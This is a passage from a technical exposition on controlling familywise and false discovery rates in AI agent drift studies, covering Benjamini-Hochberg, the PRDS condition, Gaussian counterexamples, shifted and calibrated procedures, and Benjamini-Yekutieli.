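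The independent unit is the item in these simulations but the run in a drift study. A study with 20 runs is therefore below Arawjo's minimum for the bootstrap, even if each run includes thousands of questions. The Westfall–Young permutation method controlled the FWER better with 15 items, at 4.9 percent for continuous scores and 4.1 percent for ratings. Arawjo does not recommend it, partly because its FWER reached 6.9 percent for 50 yes-or-no items and partly because it took about half a second per analysis instead of 14 milliseconds. The extra time hardly matters when analysing a single drift study.

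### An audit with decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, used shuffling to audit a language model's mistakes. They listed yes-or-no properties of test questions, such as whether a question requires several lookups, and checked which ones go with more or fewer errors. Their procedure, JANUS, creates decoys by shuffling the labels of one property at a time. It uses the decoys to estimate how many of the real properties would pass a given threshold by chance, then checks the selected properties on separate questions.

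JANUS has no guaranteed error rate, and its results depend on the number of decoys. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors in one dataset with 41 properties, which removed all real associations. Before the check on separate questions, JANUS still selected at least one property 40 percent of the time with 41 decoys and 10 percent of the time with 1,000. When there are as many decoys as real properties, there is close to an even chance that at least one real property beats every decoy by luck, and JANUS then estimates that none of its selections are false.

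JANUS was compared with maxT, which shuffled the errors 499,999 times while keeping each question's properties together. In a controlled test with ten candidate properties, maxT selected three and JANUS selected six, and all the selected properties passed the check on separate questions. On two public benchmarks, neither method selected any properties.

Repantis and colleagues claim familywise control for maxT only when no property is related to the errors, which is weak control. They note that strong control would require further conditions, for example that real effects of some properties leave the null distributions of the others unchanged, and they do not claim it for arbitrary lists of properties. Their controlled test contains a real effect by design, since long chains of lookups make the questions harder, so the guarantee does not cover the three findings from that test.

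## Benjamini-Hochberg and positive dependence

In the running example, the max-statistic method found 15 changed metrics, more than Bonferroni or Holm. Researchers who are content to limit the FDR can use looser thresholds, and most use the procedure Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It needs only the p-values, but it does not guarantee control of the FDR under every kind of correlation.

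### The procedure

Researchers choose a level q for the FDR and sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. They find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ qk/m,

and reject the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, they reject nothing.

Only the kth p-value has to meet its own threshold. Hemerik sets an exercise with the p-values 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720. At q = 0.05, the first three thresholds are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The two smallest p-values are above theirs, but the third equals its threshold, so the procedure rejects all three hypotheses.

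For the kth smallest p-value, the adjusted p-value is the lowest value of m × p₍ⱼ₎/j among all ranks j from k to m. In the running example, the five metrics in a cluster share a p-value, so this lowest value always occurs at the last rank in a cluster.

| Cluster | p-value | Last rank | Threshold at that rank | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 5 | 0.00625 | 0.0016 |
| B | 0.0013 | 10 | 0.0125 | 0.0052 |
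| C | 0.004 | 15 | 0.01875 | 0.011 |
| D | 0.012 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| E | 0.09 | 25 | 0.03125 | 0.14 |
| F | 0.3 | 30 | 0.0375 | 0.40 |
| G | 0.5 | 35 | 0.04375 | 0.57 |
| H | 0.8 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The largest qualifying rank is 20, so the researchers report all 20 metrics in clusters A to D. Cluster D's adjusted p-value of 0.024 means that the researchers would still report cluster D if they had set q at 2.4 percent. It does not mean that the cluster's findings have a 2.4 percent chance of being false.

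The copies within each cluster do not lower the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold here. With one metric per cluster, cluster D would rank fourth of eight, and its threshold would still be 0.05 × 4/8 = 0.025. Measuring everything five times multiplies both the rank and the number of tests by five. Bonferroni's threshold does fall, from 0.00625 to 0.00125.

Benjamini-Hochberg can give many more significant results than FWER control on real data. For 279 predictors of house prices, Holm's procedure gave 36 significant results, and Hemerik found 58 with Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, reanalysed a study that compared children with higher and lower lead exposure on 35 psychological and classroom measures. Hochberg's procedure showed a harmful effect on two of the measures, and Benjamini-Hochberg showed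 a harmful effect on nine.

### Proof for independent metrics

Let R be the number of rejections. An unchanged metric adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion if the procedure rejects its null hypothesis, and nothing otherwise. The FDR is the sum of the average contributions from all m₀ unchanged metrics. This sum is difficult to analyse because R depends partly on each metric's own p-value. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof that avoids this difficulty.

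Take an unchanged metric i, replace its p-value pᵢ with zero, and let Rᵢ be the number of rejections that result. Rᵢ depends only on the other metrics. The procedure rejects hypothesis i in the real data exactly when

pᵢ ≤ qRᵢ/m,

and in that case R = Rᵢ. To see why, suppose that pᵢ is at or below this threshold. With pᵢ set to zero, Rᵢ of the p-values were at or below it, and they still are when pᵢ returns to its real value. The procedure therefore makes at least Rᵢ rejections, including hypothesis i. It cannot make more, because raising a p-value never adds rejections. In the other direction, if the procedure rejects hypothesis i, then pᵢ ≤ qR/m, and R is at most Rᵢ.

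If pᵢ is independent of the other p-values, it is also independent of Rᵢ. Its chance of being at or below qRᵢ/m is then at most qRᵢ/m, so the metric's average contribution is at most

(1/Rᵢ) × (qRᵢ/m) = q/m.

Summing over the m₀ unchanged metrics gives FDR ≤ q × m₀/m. The FDR equals this bound if the p-values of unchanged metrics are uniformly distributed. Permutation p-values take only certain values, so with few runs the FDR can be below the bound.

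Rᵢ cancels because the threshold grows in proportion to the number of rejections. If the list of rejections is ten times as long, an unchanged metric is ten times as likely to appear on it but makes up a tenth as much of it. Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that if the thresholds grew faster than the number of rejections, the FDR of independent tests would rise as the real changes became stronger.

The proof requires each unchanged metric to be independent of all the others, although the changed metrics can depend on one another in any way. Few drift studies meet this requirement, because refusal categories that share a memory also share chance errors.

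### The PRDS condition

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved the same bound, q × m₀/m, under a weaker condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the true null hypotheses.

The definition uses increasing sets. A set D of possible outcomes (p₁, …, pₘ) is increasing if raising any of the p-values in an outcome never takes it out of D. For example, the outcomes with at most three rejections form an increasing set. The p-values satisfy PRDS if, for every true null hypothesis i and every increasing set D, the probability

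P((p₁, …, pₘ) ∈ D | pᵢ = u)

never decreases as u increases.

In other words, when an unchanged metric looks less like drift, the other metrics must be at least as likely to look less like drift too. The definition conditions only on unchanged metrics, so real changes may be related to one another in any way.

A falsely rejected metric adds most to the FDR when few other metrics are rejected with it. Dependence can therefore inflate the FDR if an unchanged metric's p-value, pᵢ, comes with few other rejections when it is very small but with many when it is moderately small, since those rejections raise the threshold just enough to reject that metric too. PRDS rules out this pattern because it requires a smaller pᵢ to make many rejections at least as likely as a larger pᵢ would.

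The proof makes this precise. Let tₖ = qk/m be the threshold for k rejections. The average contribution of unchanged metric i is the sum over k of (1/k) × P(pᵢ ≤ tₖ and R = k). Since P(pᵢ ≤ tₖ) is at most qk/m, this sum is no more than

(q/m) × Σₖ P(R = k | pᵢ ≤ tₖ).

If every term had the same condition, the probabilities would add up to one. But the condition loosens as k grows. Under PRDS, loosening it can only make long lists less likely, so each term is at most

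P(R ≥ k | pᵢ ≤ tₖ) − P(R ≥ k + 1 | pᵢ ≤ tₖ₊₁).

In the sum, the subtracted part of each term cancels the first part of the next. Only P(R ≥ 1 | pᵢ ≤ t₁) remains, and it equals 1. The contribution is therefore at most q/m, as it was for independent metrics.

In *Two simple sufficient conditions for FDR control*, Blanchard and Roquain (2008) prove FDR control from one condition on the procedure and one on the dependence between p-values. The procedure must be self-consistent, which means that when it reports R findings, each has a p-value of at most qR/m. The dependence must keep each unchanged metric's average contribution to the false discovery proportion at or below q/m. PRDS ensures the second condition for any procedure in which larger p-values never increase the number of findings.

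Benjamini-Hochberg produces the longest self-consistent list. Shortening that list afterwards can make it no longer self-consistent. If researchers delete 15 findings about writing style from a list of 20, the maximum p-value allowed for each of the remaining five falls from 0.025 to 0.00625.

### Designs that satisfy PRDS

Identical metrics satisfy the condition, because when one p-value is larger, so are its copies. Independent clusters of identical metrics satisfy it too, because a metric's p-value is unrelated to those in other clusters. The guarantee therefore covers the running example, whichever clusters have drifted.

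That example also uses all of the permitted error. If nothing has drifted, the FDR is the chance of any rejection, which is the error rate of the Simes test. Zhang (2026) shows in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* that, for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, this error rate never exceeds the chosen level at sufficiently small levels, and equals it only if the p-values form independent groups of identical values. Strongly but imperfectly correlated metrics leave part of the permitted error unused, which fits Hemerik's remark that Benjamini-Hochberg tends to be conservative under strong positive dependence.

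One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics satisfy PRDS if every unchanged metric has a correlation of zero or more with every other metric. If an unchanged metric has the statistic x and a correlation of ρ with another metric, the other metric's expected statistic shifts by ρx, and its variance does not depend on x. A larger x therefore tends to raise the other statistic and lower its p-value when ρ is positive, and has no effect when ρ is zero.

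Benjamini and Yekutieli expect clinical trials with many outcomes to meet this requirement, because differences between patients affect all of a patient's outcomes in the same way and so make the correlations positive. The treatment may add negative correlations, but only between outcomes that it affects. A drift study is similar if some runs happen to be more cautious than others in every refusal category. But memory can also make some runs cautious and others bold without changing the average refusal rate. The refusal rate may then be negatively correlated with a metric that has changed, which would violate PRDS.

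Comparing several kinds of memory with one control group on the same metric also produces positive correlations, because an unusually low control average raises every difference. For t-tests, Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that the procedure controls the false discovery rate when all the one-sided tests share one estimate of the standard deviation. Drift studies usually estimate the standard deviation separately for each metric, so the result for normal statistics applies only approximately. The approximation improves with more runs.

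### Two-sided tests and competing metrics

Two-sided tests can violate PRDS even when every correlation is positive. Suppose metric 1 has not changed, metric 2 has risen by three standard errors, and their test statistics have a correlation of 0.8.

- If metric 1's statistic is 0, its two-sided p-value is 1. Metric 2's statistic then has an average of 3 and exceeds 2 about 95 percent of the time.
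- If metric 1's statistic is 3 or −3, its p-value is 0.0027. The two signs are equally likely, and they move metric 2's average to 5.4 or 0.6. Its statistic exceeds 2 nearly always in one case and about 1 percent of the time in the other, or about half the time overall.

So a smaller p-value for the unchanged metric makes a larger p-value for the changed metric more likely, the opposite of what PRDS requires. A one-sided test avoids this because it gives 3 and −3 different p-values.

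The sign of a correlation means little for two-sided tests, because they ignore direction. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, note that PRDS is much harder to verify for two-sided tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli could establish it only in special cases, such as when the unchanged metrics are independent of the changed ones and satisfy PRDS among themselves. Real clusters can easily violate that independence, for example if memory affects four of five related refusal categories but not the fifth.

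PRDS is sufficient but not necessary for FDR control, so a violation does not prove that the FDR is too high. Hemerik writes that Benjamini-Hochberg often controls the FDR in practice, especially with two-sided p-values. However, Dobriban (2026) gives a counterexample in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, and Lei (2026) gives one with only positive correlations in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*.

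Metrics that are shares of a fixed total also generally violate PRDS. Suppose five budget shares have correlations of −0.25 and researchers test each share for an increase. When an unchanged share reaches a statistic of 2 by chance, the expected statistic of every other share falls by 0.5, so PRDS fails if even one of the five is unchanged.

### Evidence about the correlations

PRDS describes how the test statistics would vary together if researchers repeated the whole study with new runs of the same agent. A correlation matrix computed across different models is only indirect evidence of this. Harfi and colleagues compared standard benchmarks across 16 models and found an average correlation of 0.83. This can arise simply because stronger models do better on everything, and it doesn't show how the metrics' chance errors are related.

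The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. Better-trained models may refuse more harmful requests and complete more harmless tasks, which gives a positive correlation across models. Within one model, a run that stores a lesson about caution may refuse more harmful requests but complete fewer harmless tasks, which gives a negative correlation across runs.

More direct evidence comes from correlating change scores across runs in the same condition, but with ten runs per group these estimates are very rough. If the true correlation is 0.1, the estimate will be negative about a third of the time, and 40 metrics form 780 pairs, so researchers cannot confirm PRDS by checking the sign of every estimate. They need an argument from the design, for example that all the metrics are refusal rates for similar requests, scored by the same judge.

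In practice, such arguments are rare. MIT's lecture notes report difficulty finding papers by biologists that use these methods and sufficiently check their conditions. Blanchard and Roquain expect practitioners to keep using the standard procedure even when they cannot formally verify that it is valid.

### Why an uncorrected test finds the same 20 metrics

In the running example, Benjamini-Hochberg reports the same 20 metrics as an uncorrected test at 0.05 because no p-value lies between 0.025 and 0.05. If cluster D had a p-value of 0.03, the uncorrected test would still report it, but Benjamini-Hochberg would not.

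Whether cluster D is reported also depends on the other findings. If clusters A, B and C all had p-values of 0.6, cluster D would occupy the first five ranks and need a p-value of at most 0.00625. Its p-value is 0.012, so the researchers would report nothing. Without correction, they would still report cluster D's five metrics.

The next table compares the FDR of the two methods for eight independent clusters, assuming both methods always detect the clusters that have drifted.

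| Clusters that have drifted | FDR with no correction | FDR with Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 5% |
| One | 16% | 4.4% |
| Two | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Four | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The uncorrected test happens to keep the FDR below 5 percent when half the clusters have drifted, but its FDR is several times higher when few have. Researchers do not know in advance how many have drifted. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the FDR at or below 5 percent in every row because its threshold tightens when there are few small p-values.

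### Choosing one-sided tests in advance

For some metrics, researchers mainly fear change in one direction, such as a fall in refusals of weapons requests. Committing to a one-sided test before seeing the results gives them more power. Suppose an uncorrected two-sided test at 0.05 would detect a change 80 percent of the time. At 0.025, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for 20 findings, a two-sided test would detect it 71 percent of the time and a one-sided test 80 percent. The one-sided test needs about 17 percent fewer runs than the two-sided test to reach 80 percent power at that threshold.

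One-sided tests can also better justify the guarantee, because non-negative correlations are then enough for PRDS. When researchers test for a fall, a metric that has risen still counts as a true null hypothesis, so its correlations with the other metrics must be non-negative too.

One-sided tests miss drift in the other direction. Suppose the researchers test all 40 metrics for a fall in refusals, but refusals in cluster D have risen. The one-sided p-value for cluster D is 0.994, so the researchers report 15 metrics instead of 20. They can't fix this by switching direction after seeing the data, because that doubles the chance of a false finding for each metric.

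A developer may worry both that an agent will refuse fewer harmful requests and that it will complete fewer harmless tasks. These metrics tend to move in opposite directions, so the one-sided statistics for the two declines are negatively correlated, and testing them together violates PRDS.

A solution is to apply Benjamini-Hochberg separately to each of the two groups of tests, at level q/2, and then merge the two lists of findings. The false findings from each list make up no larger a share of the merged list than of the original list, so the FDR of the merged list is at most q/2 + q/2 = q. This holds however the two groups are related, provided that each satisfies PRDS.

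The same approach can detect drift in both directions if researchers test all the metrics for a fall at q/2 and, separately, for a rise at q/2. If the statistics are normally distributed and no correlation is negative, both sets of tests satisfy PRDS, but ordinary two-sided tests on the same data may not.

The number of findings lost depends on how evenly the changes are split between rises and falls. If clusters A and B have fallen and C and D have risen, cluster D's one-sided p-value of 0.006 is just below its threshold of 0.025 × 10/40, or 0.00625, and the researchers still find all 20 metrics. If D is the only cluster to have risen, its threshold is 0.025 × 5/40, or 0.0031, and they find only 15.

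## When Benjamini-Hochberg can exceed its stated error rate

Two-sided tests often violate PRDS, the condition under which Benjamini-Hochberg provably controls the FDR. For almost twenty years, many statisticians believed that the procedure controls the FDR even then if the test statistics are normally distributed, whatever their correlations. Reiner-Benaim supported this belief in 2007 with simulations and partial proofs. In a 2010 review, Benjamini described the evidence as convincing but noted the lack of a complete proof. Sarkar (2023), in *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing*, still called finding one "an urgent and important undertaking".

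In July 2026, Dobriban showed that the conjecture is false, using a proof from GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI language model. Dobriban gave the model only the definition of the procedure and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. It produced a counterexample after about 90 minutes.

In the counterexample, every test statistic depends on one shared factor Z, which has a standard normal distribution.

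| Type of metric | Share of all metrics | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96% | 0.3Z + noise |
| Moderately changed | 1% | 2.4 − 0.3Z + noise |
| Strongly changed | 3% | 4.4 − 0.72Z + noise |

The noise is independent and gives each statistic a variance of 1. If researchers apply Benjamini-Hochberg at a nominal 1 percent, the FDR is above 1.04 percent once there are enough metrics, compared with 0.96 percent if the metrics were independent.

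Simulations can easily miss such a small excess. Dobriban simulated 100,000 studies at each of three sizes. With 20,000 tests, the estimated FDR was 1.036 percent, and its confidence interval was entirely above 1 percent. With 5,000 or 10,000 tests, the interval included 1 percent.

### How one shared factor raises the error rate

In a drift study, the shared factor could be caution. Suppose memory makes an agent complete more tasks but doesn't affect its refusal rates. In some studies, the runs with memory will by chance be more cautious than the controls, so all the refusal rates will seem to rise and the real increases in task completion will look smaller than they are. In other studies, the runs with memory will be less cautious, so the refusal rates will seem to fall and the increases in task completion will look larger than they are.

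A two-sided test reacts to a shift in either direction, so unusually cautious and unusually bold runs both produce more small p-values than usual among the unchanged refusal metrics. At a fixed threshold, this would not raise the average number of false findings. Because each p-value is valid, runs with ordinary levels of caution would have fewer false findings than average, which would exactly offset the extra ones.

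But the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is not fixed. For R findings among m metrics, it is t = qR/m, where q is the nominal FDR. If π₀ is the share of metrics that are unchanged and F₀(t) is the share of those with p-values at or below t, the false discovery proportion is

FDP = qπ₀ × F₀(t)/t.

The ratio F₀(t)/t is the actual number of false findings divided by the average number at threshold t. At a fixed t, this ratio averages 1 over many studies. In Dobriban's example, t depends on the same factor as the ratio, so the average can exceed 1. The next table shows this for three values of the factor, assuming a very large number of tests.

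| Factor Z | Average statistic of strongly changed metrics | Threshold t | F₀(t)/t | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (bold) | 5.84 | 0.00034 | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| 0 | 4.40 | 0.00027 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 2 (cautious) | 2.96 | 0.0000004 | 3.5 | 3.4% |

When the runs are bold, the real changes look larger, so more of them are significant and the threshold loosens by about a quarter. The unchanged metrics also shift away from zero, and the share of them that passes the threshold is 6.5 times as large as when Z is 0.

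When the runs are cautious, most of the real changes fail to pass and the threshold becomes very strict. The problem remains because a shift in the unchanged metrics multiplies their chance of passing by more when the threshold is stricter. Few metrics pass, but a larger share of them are false findings.

Values of Z beyond ±2 occur in only 4.6 percent of studies but contribute 27 percent of the FDR.

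In this example, unchanged metrics are positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with the changed ones. The negative correlations are not essential, because reversing the sign of every unchanged metric's statistic makes all the correlations positive without changing any two-sided p-value.

### How large the excess can be

Lei looked for the largest possible excess and found larger ones than Dobriban did. For each nominal level, the table gives an FDR that some set of correlated Gaussian tests can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

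| Nominal FDR | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 28.0% |

The two-sided examples use only positive correlations. Nearly all the metrics are unchanged and almost uncorrelated, while the few that changed move fully with the shared factor. At a nominal error rate of 5 percent, the false discovery proportion (FDP) is close to 5 percent in about 84 percent of studies. In the rest, the factor has fallen by more than one standard deviation, which weakens the real effects and raises the FDP. In about 0.3 percent of studies, practically all the findings are false.

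The one-sided examples need negative correlations, because without them the tests would satisfy PRDS. Lei makes the unchanged metrics correlate positively with one another and negatively with the changed ones. A drift study could have the same pattern if it tested for increases in both refusals and task completion when only task completion had changed.

Lei also proved that no constant multiple of the nominal level limits the FDR for all Gaussian tests. As q shrinks, the lower bound for two-sided tests approaches

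q × [√ln(1/q)/(2√π) + 0.65],

so its ratio to q grows without limit. The growth is very slow, however. At a nominal level of one in a million, the ratio is about 1.8 for two-sided tests and 2.7 for one-sided tests.

### An example with eight metrics

Lei's examples approach these rates only as the number of tests goes to infinity. Lyu and Wang (2026), in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, found that with one-sided tests the FDR can exceed the nominal level for as few as eight metrics, although the excess is smaller. In their example, six metrics are unchanged and two have changed, and the FDR is 21/20 of the nominal level, or 5.25 percent when the nominal level is 5 percent.

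One arrangement with this FDR has eight metrics, six of them unchanged. Three of the unchanged metrics are identical, and the other three are their exact mirror image, so when one trio has the p-value u, the other has 1 − u. The two changed metrics usually have a p-value of 0.03125, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for five findings out of eight. Each changed metric is paired with one trio, and its p-value rises above 0.05 whenever that trio's p-value is 0.01875 or less. There are three possible outcomes.

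- In 3.75 percent of studies, one trio has a p-value of at most 0.01875. The researchers report only those three metrics, and all three findings are false.
- In 2.5 percent of studies, one trio has a p-value between 0.01875 and 0.03125. The researchers report that trio and both changed metrics, so 60 percent of the findings are false.
- In all other studies, they report nothing.

The FDR is 3.75 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 5.25 percent. The changed metrics raise it because they loosen the threshold enough for a trio to pass that would otherwise have failed, but are not on the list when the trio passes on its own.

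The same FDR is possible with 40 metrics, because replacing each of the eight metrics with five identical copies leaves the thresholds unchanged. But the p-values of real metrics are unlikely to jump like this, and the example does not cover real changes that only shift a normal distribution.

If all the statistics are copies of one Gaussian variable or its mirror image, as here, eight is the smallest number of metrics for which the FDR can exceed a nominal level below 50 percent. Lyu and Wang also prove that the FDR stays below 1.135 times the nominal level for any number of such metrics, so at a nominal 5 percent it stays below about 5.7 percent. Lei's higher figure of 8.1 percent comes from metrics that are only partly correlated.

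### Upper limits on the FDR

Counterexamples show how bad the FDR can get, but researchers also need to know how bad it cannot get. Su (2018), in *The FDR-Linking Theorem*, derived a limit that depends only on the unchanged metrics. Suppose a study has V false findings and the largest of their p-values is p. Benjamini-Hochberg allows this only if p ≤ qR/m, so the total number of findings R is at least mp/q. Therefore

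FDP = V/R ≤ qV/(mp).

The right-hand side contains no p-values of changed metrics. However the real changes behave, they cannot push the FDP above the largest value that this expression takes over the possible sets of false findings. If the unchanged metrics satisfy PRDS among themselves, averaging over studies gives

FDR ≤ q + q ln(1/q).

At a nominal 5 percent, the limit is 20 percent for any number of metrics. Su's condition covers two-sided tests whose correlations all come from one shared factor, such as caution. Lei proved a sharper result for these tests. As the nominal level shrinks, the ratio of the worst-case FDR to the nominal level grows at the same rate as in Lei's examples, with the same leading constant. Lei conjectures that this holds for all Gaussian tests.

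Shang and Guo allow correlations of either sign, but require them to weaken as metrics get further apart in a list. Independent clusters of limited size meet this requirement if the members of each cluster are next to each other, but a caution factor that affects every metric equally does not. Their upper limit on the FDR is the nominal level times a multiplier that does not grow with the number of tests but is large, ranging from about 2.5 to 28 in their calculations. For two-sided tests at a nominal 5 percent, the multiplier is 14.6 if no metrics have changed and 9.5 if half have, so the FDR limits are 73 and 48 percent.

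These limits are too loose to be useful for 40 metrics. Under any dependence, the FDR is at most 4.3 times the nominal level, or 21 percent. Su's limit is 20 percent, and Shang and Guo's is much higher. In their comparison at a nominal 10 percent, their limit becomes the smaller one only beyond about 8,000 tests. The limits are also far above the actual FDR in typical cases. In their simulations with no real changes, the FDR stayed between 9 and 11 percent.

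### What is known about 40 metrics

No one has established the worst-case FDR for 40 two-sided Gaussian tests. The examples by Dobriban and Lei rely on very large numbers of tests, so they don't show that the FDR can reach 6.3 percent, or even exceed 5 percent, with 40. Dobriban leaves open whether Benjamini-Hochberg always controls the FDR with fewer tests.

Even when no metric has drifted, it is only partly known whether Benjamini-Hochberg stays within its stated error rate. For a given number of two-sided Gaussian tests, Zhang's guarantee holds if the nominal level is small enough, but the proof does not specify how small. At the usual 5 percent, Zhang's proof for arbitrary correlations covers only three tests. If each metric is correlated with at most a fixed number of others, as in independent clusters of limited size, the chance of a false finding also stays within 5 percent once there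 are enough metrics, but the proof does not show whether 40 are enough. Lyu and Wang show that for one-sided tests with no positive correlations and no real changes, the chance is at most 5.15 percent at a nominal 5 percent, however many tests there are.

Researchers who know the correlations can calculate a more useful limit. Ghosh and Sarkar (2026), in *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, derive one for two-sided Gaussian tests from the weights

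wᵢ = 1 − Rᵢ²,

where Rᵢ² is the share of the variance in metric i's statistic that the other statistics can predict. A metric that is independent of all the others has a weight of 1, and an exact copy of another metric has a weight of 0.

Suppose 40 metrics form eight independent clusters of five, and every pair in a cluster has a correlation of 0.3. Each weight is 0.81, and the FDR at a nominal 5 percent is at most 9.5 percent. If half the metrics have changed, the limit falls to 4.8 percent, so the procedure provably controls the FDR. With correlations of 0.6, the two limits rise to 30 and 15 percent, which are higher than the corresponding general limits that hold under any dependence.

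### Calibrating each metric separately

Known correlations can also be used to correct the procedure itself. Fithian and Lei (2020), in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, adjust the threshold for each metric separately. This keeps each unchanged metric's average contribution to the FDR at or below q/m, the bound that independent metrics satisfy automatically (*Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*, 2022).

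For Gaussian statistics with known correlations, researchers can calculate the contribution of metric j as follows.

1. From every other statistic, subtract the part that metric j predicts. If metric j has not changed, the remainders are independent of it.
2. Hold the remainders fixed and let metric j's statistic take every value it could have if the metric had not changed. At each value, add back the predicted parts to reconstruct the other statistics.
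3. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg at each value. Record 1/R if the procedure rejects the null hypothesis for metric j, and zero otherwise.
4. Average the recorded numbers, weighting each by the probability of its value.

If the average is above q/m, metric j needs a stricter threshold, and if it is below, the threshold can be looser. This prevents the problem in Dobriban's example because the calculation accounts for how a shift in an unchanged metric coincides with changes in the number of other findings. Under PRDS, the resulting procedure always produces at least as many findings as Benjamini-Hochberg.

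Because the method gives every metric its own threshold, the final list can be shorter than the calibration assumed, and each false finding would then make up a larger share of it. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) points out that the method handles this with an extra pruning step that uses random numbers. Two researchers with the same data could therefore report different metrics.

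### Shifted procedures

Sarkar's method keeps a single set of thresholds but changes the test statistics. It divides each squared statistic by the weight wᵢ, converts the result to a p-value and applies Benjamini-Hochberg with stricter thresholds to compensate for the larger statistics.

When the other statistics are held fixed, an unchanged metric's statistic has a variance of wᵢ and a mean that depends on the others. Dividing by √wᵢ restores the variance to 1. Sarkar proves that the chance of the new p-value falling below a threshold then grows no more than proportionally with the threshold, whatever the mean is. A longer list of findings therefore cannot raise an unchanged metric's chance of rejection by more than it reduces each false finding's share of the list, so the FDR stays within its limit for any known, invertible correlation matrix.

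The price is power. With equal weights, the threshold for a single finding is the same as Bonferroni's, and it loosens more slowly than Benjamini-Hochberg's as the number of findings grows. The table applies the procedure to the p-values from the running example, but assumes that metrics in a cluster are correlated rather than identical. (With identical metrics the weights are zero, and the method does not work.)

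| Correlation within clusters | Threshold for 20 findings | Metrics reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.0057 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.0019 | 10 |

With no correlation, the shifted procedure is identical to Benjamini-Hochberg. At a correlation of 0.9, it finds the same ten metrics as Holm, which needs no correlation matrix and gives the stronger FWER guarantee. Shifting does better when only some of the metrics are strongly correlated. Ghosh and Sarkar show that those metrics can get looser thresholds than under Benjamini-Hochberg, and they give an example in which the shifted procedure detects real effects that Benjamini-Hochberg misses.

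### Estimating 780 correlations

Researchers studying drift don't know the correlation matrix, and 40 metrics have 780 pairwise correlations to estimate. If the metrics are in fact independent and researchers have 30 runs in two groups, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.19, and the largest of the 780 estimates will typically be above 0.5.

The weights are even harder to estimate, because each depends on how well 39 other metrics predict one. With ten runs per group, there are 18 independent deviations from the group averages. Any 18 metrics can usually predict another perfectly within the sample, so all the estimated weights are zero, even if the metrics are unrelated. With 31 runs per group, the other 39 metrics would still seem to explain 65 percent of the variance in an independent metric, giving an average weight of 0.35 instead of 1.

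Ghosh and Sarkar developed a shifted procedure that accounts for this uncertainty. It replaces each weight with a lower confidence bound and controls the FDR exactly, provided the covariance estimate comes from data independent of the test statistics, such as a pilot study. For 40 metrics in two groups, the pilot needs at least 42 runs for the estimated matrix to be invertible. With so few runs, the confidence bounds will be close to zero and the thresholds close to Bonferroni's.

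Researchers could reduce the number of unknowns by assuming a simple structure, such as one caution factor or a few clusters with equal correlations. The FDR guarantee would then depend on that assumption, which is hard to test with only a few dozen runs. Another problem is that Sarkar's version for t-tests assumes the covariance matrix is known except for one common scale, but refusal rates and personality scores each have their own unknown variance.

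## Benjamini-Yekutieli and procedures built on e-values

Researchers who can't show that their metrics satisfy PRDS, and don't know the correlations, can still control the FDR if they accept stricter thresholds. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR under any dependence if researchers divide the level q by the harmonic sum

hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

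For 40 metrics, the sum hₘ is 4.28, so a level of 5 percent becomes 1.17 percent. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, so the threshold for the kth smallest p-value is qk/(m × hₘ).

| Rank | p-value in the running example | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | 0.00029 | 0.00125 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 | 0.0063 |
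| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 | 0.0029 | 0.0125 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.0019 | 0.0044 | 0.0188 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0024 | 0.0058 | 0.025 |

Cluster C passes at rank 15 and cluster D fails at rank 20, so the researchers report the 15 metrics in clusters A, B and C.

### Where the harmonic sum comes from

The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at level q uses thresholds that divide the p-values from 0 to q into m slices of width q/m, where m is the number of metrics. With 40 metrics and q at 5 percent, each slice is 0.00125 wide. If an unchanged metric's p-value falls in slice j, it is above the threshold for j − 1 findings, so the procedure can reject that metric's hypothesis only if it reports at least j findings. The metric therefore adds at most 1/j to the false discovery proportion.

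A uniformly distributed p-value falls in each slice with probability q/m. The metric's average contribution is therefore at most

(q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) = q × hₘ/m.

Summing over the m₀ unchanged metrics gives FDR ≤ q × hₘ × m₀/m, and dividing q by hₘ brings the bound back to q × m₀/m. The bound holds under any dependence because deriving it requires no assumption about the other p-values.

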